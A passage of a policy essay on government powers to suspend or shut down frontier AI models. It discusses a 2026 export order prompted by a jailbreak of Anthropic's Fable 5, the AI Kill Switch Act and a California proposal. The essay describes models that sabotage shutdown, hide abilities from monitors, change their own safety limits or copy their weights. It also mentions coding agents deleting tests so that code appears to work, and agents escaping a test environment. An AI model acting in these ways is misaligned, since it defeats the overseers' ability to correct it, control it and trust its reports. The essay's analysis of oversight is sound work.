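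Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. These included one of Anthropic's own smaller models and models from two competitors. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have switched to another model.

Part of the dispute came from how Anthropic designs its safeguards. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets one of these harmless requests through has beaten a safeguard without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did no more than that, and that the company had not seen a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

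Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter two days after the order. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, though it may have had intelligence it could not share.

A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.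 This dispute does not prove that the order was retaliation, but without a published standard the government had no easy way to rebut that suspicion.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked which tests the department had relied on, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would have to happen before the department lifted the order, and who would decide.

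### How users abroad reacted

The loss of the models weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) observed that foreign governments and commentators worried less about Fable 5 itself than about the precedent.

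A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted it to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete at that level and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Contracts alone would have helped little in June, because a European company's contract with Anthropic does not bind the Commerce Department.

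The order may also have helped the countries it was aimed at. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that restrictions encourage AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, and that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. American export controls would not reach a customer who moved to one of those models.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The more powerful model came back first because Anthropic already knew who its users were. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,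 2026) reports that he confirmed the decision on X. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. After the emergency measure ended, the baseline was stricter than before, as also happened after some of OpenAI's pauses later that year.

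The government had ordered a worldwide suspension over a problem that a narrow fix resolved. If officials had been able to demand the fix within a few days, or to restrict only cybersecurity requests while Anthropic worked on it, most users could have kept using the model. Anthropic was better prepared for measures like these than for one based on nationality.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of these commitments remain undisclosed. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

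The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's official policy. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Under it, officials were to develop a classified process for identifying the most capable models, and the government might get up to 30 days' access to them before release. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence to serve its foreign customers. After a government request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers.

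To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
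| Ease of use | It needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | It needs specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to set different responses for different scores, but it would need its own testers because developers have an interest in low scores. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. By then, the attack itself would be the trigger, so a scale meant to prevent attacks should put a high-scoring jailbreak in the top class before anyone uses it.

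### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced a bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to stop an AI system. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, though Anadolu Agency called that disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

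The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The department would update these definitions every year.

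The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could train a very capable model and have almost no sales in its first year. The department could correct this when updating the definitions, since the bill requires it to consider a system's capabilities as well as the burden on small businesses.

The bill has two tiers. As a baseline, covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The emergency power begins once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events would qualify:

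- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

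Only the second of these requires harm. Read literally, the definition would cover an agent that deleted a customer's tests to make its code appear to work, because the agent would have pursued an unintended goal. Coding agents do such things without endangering anybody. The Secretary would have to respond in proportion, so a trivial incident should not lead to a shutdown. But the definition is so broad that companies would have little idea what could lead to an order.

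In another respect, the bill is too narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. The Secretary could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster unless it had already done something else on the list. The law on grid emergencies, by contrast, lets the President act on imminent danger.

Covered incidents must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in might not have triggered the power, because it began in a test. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued this, and the government's could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could settle this by stating that the exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

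The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified either. Researchers had found it by testing, and nobody had reported any deaths or damage. If the bill had been law, the Commerce Department could still have used its export powers, because the bill does not remove them.

In an emergency, the bill would let the Secretary order any "proportionate" action. News reports said the government might slow a model or disable one ability before shutting it down, but the bill's examples of emergency actions, which come from the baseline, include neither step. When the department wrote the baseline rules, it would have to consider requiring companies to prepare such milder steps, including a switch to a backup system or an earlier model, but it could decide not to. If companies had not prepared them, the Secretary might have to choose between suspending a few accounts and stopping the whole model.

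A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where possible. Officials would then check that it had complied. Preserving records is sensible because investigators would need them to find the cause. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules.

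The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The department would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. A company that fixed the fault after two weeks would have missed the 48-hour window, and it would have no other procedure under the bill for asking the Secretary to end the order.

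### California's proposal

California's November 2026 report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends that the state be able to halt a model. Governor Newsom had asked for the report in a September executive order, and four outside experts advised on it, according to Random Lengths News. They included Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology.

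The report emphasizes the baseline more than the federal bill does. The state would set safety and security standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they trained, developed and deployed their models. Licensed auditors would do the testing and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and prove that they could shut a model down.

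The auditors matter to the emergency tier too, because officials who must act within hours need to hear from someone who already knows the model. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can put pressure on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

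Under a California proposal, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters says the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain the system itself. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger passed. The company could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

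The test for ending an order still needs more detail, because a model that has stopped attacking may only have paused. Officials could ask an auditor to confirm that the fix works before they withdraw the order.

The recommendations are not binding, and California still has no power to shut a model down in this way. Legislators were due to return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Some of the largest AI companies are based in California, so an order from its officials could affect users around the world, much as Lutnick's order did.

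### The powers compared

| | American export controls | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; used in June 2026 | In force | Bill | Recommendation |
| Event | Feared use by foreign military intelligence | Breach of duties or a serious risk | One of four listed incidents | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control |
| Evidence required | No published standard | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Secretary's finding that the incident has occurred | Compelling evidence |
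| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | State officials |
| First measure available | Licence for all foreign users | Request to comply or reduce the risk | Any proportionate action, such as suspending an account | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Review | None promised in the letters | EU courts | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Court, which can suspend the order |
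| End | At the Secretary's discretion | No set date | No set date | When the imminent danger has passed |

Only California's proposal includes a condition for ending an order, and none of the four includes an expiry date. They are all weaker in this respect than the American law on grid emergencies, which limits each order to 15 days.

### How much evidence should an order need?

The Cato Institute wants emergency powers over AI to have objective triggers and limits on their scope and duration. The June order supports its case. The order covered every foreigner, although the threat concerned a few countries' intelligence services. The administration, already in a dispute with the company, decided by itself when the emergency began and ended. An objective trigger, such as a jailbreak that gives attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere, would have required officials to compare Fable 5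 with other models before issuing the order.

Objective triggers can also come too late. The bill's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are easy to verify because they measure harm that has already happened. An agent that copies its weights to foreign servers may cause no measurable damage for weeks, and by the time it does, nobody may be able to stop it.

The cost-loss rule can reconcile the two positions. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone reports a jailbreak and officials see a 5% chance that it gives attackers powerful new abilities. If it does, attackers will cause $200 million of damage a day, and suspending the model would prevent half of that. On average, the suspension would prevent $5 million of damage a day (5% × 50% × $200 million). If the suspension would cost $3 million a day, officials should order it, even though the alarm is probably false.

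Three days later, testers find that several public models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 1%. The suspension now prevents an average loss of only $1 million a day, so officials should end it. By then the developer may have trained a filter that prevents 40% of the damage, an average of $800,000 a day. The filter costs $200,000 a day in blocked work, so it is worth keeping.

The same evidence can therefore justify a three-day suspension but not a three-week one. A law could let officials order a 72-hour suspension on incomplete evidence, preferably limited to a single ability or group of users, and require stronger evidence for each extension. Independent testers would use that time to find out whether the danger was real. A long, complete shutdown would then need something close to the proof that Cato wants.

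Cato's proposal that a declaration lapse unless legislators ratify it, perhaps within 14 days, would add a political check. With that limit, Congress would have had to vote by June 26, also the deadline the four members set for Lutnick's reply. They had asked for a classified briefing if necessary, and the department would have had a strong reason to show them its evidence if the order had depended on their votes. Congress might still have approved the order for fear of blame.

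### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model can harm people uninvolved in the emergency. Network defenders use the same models as attackers to find flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that one critic of the June order warned a blunt restriction could hurt defenders and slow their repairs. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised similar concerns about businesses that would lose access to a model under the Kill Switch Act.

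Supporters of the bill reply that companies need a reliable way to stop a model regardless. Rep. Lieu's office pointed out in a statement that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. A developer that has practised a partial shutdown should also cause less disruption than one that has to improvise, as Anthropic had to when it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

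The bill only partly addresses dependent services. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the baseline rules, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident. Congress could also require the Secretary to weigh the harm an order would do to hospitals, banks and power companies, unless there was no time.

Customers can prepare too. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts cover short technical failures and permanent withdrawal, but not a government order that lasts a few weeks, such as the 18-day suspension. It advises customers to ask for prompt notice of an order, help with moving to another model, and lower fees while the service is unavailable. It also suggests that suppliers prove they can substitute another model. A hospital could choose a substitute from a different developer, in case the order covers all of the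 first developer's models, and test it once or twice a year.
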